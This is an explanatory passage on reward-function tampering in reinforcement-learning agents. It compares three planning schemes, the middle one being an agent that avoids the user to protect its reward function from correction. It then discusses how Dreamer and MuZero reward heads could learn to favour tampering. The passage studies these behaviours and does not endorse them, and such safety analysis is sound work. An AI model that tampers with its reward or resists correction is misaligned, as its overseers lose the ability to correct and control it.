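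| How the agent plans | What the best plan does |
|---|---|
| Scores futures with future reward functions | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function, but expects later actions to follow later functions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and plans as if all later actions will follow it too | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and collects diamonds once the user has corrected the program |

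The agent in the middle row protects its reward function because a corrected one would make it act against its current plan. The agent in the last row ignores that effect, so it has no reason to resist correction. Both results assume that the reward function scores only states of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The first result also assumes that the reward function gives no information about how the world will change. These assumptions can fail, for example if an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

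When planning, Dreamer and MuZero treat their own reward heads as the agent in the last row does. An imagined rollout uses the same head weights throughout, and the model does not predict how training will change them. A plan therefore gets no extra score for protecting or altering the head.

Dreamer and MuZero agents resemble the agent in the first row in how they treat the environment's reward program. Their reward heads learn to predict whatever rewards the agent received, including those received after the program changed. Suppose an agent flips the rock setting by accident and then records higher rewards. If its latent state represents the setting, the head can learn to predict more reward whenever the setting is flipped, and later plans will favor flipping it. Planning with the current head doesn't prevent this, because the head has already learned the effect of tampering. The head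 would provide the protection that Everitt and colleagues describe only if it scored future states by the reward program as it stood before any tampering.

The learned policy and values may behave differently from a single plan. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some agents that learn from the actions they actually take next behave as the middle row describes, while Q-learning may behave as the last row describes. MuZero's value targets combine ten steps of real play with a search estimate, so MuZero does not clearly fit either row.

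Everitt and colleagues derive their results from causal diagrams and call for experiments in which agents can tamper with their reward. They did not run such experiments on Dreamer or MuZero, and neither did Hibbard, de Blanc, or Cohen and colleagues.
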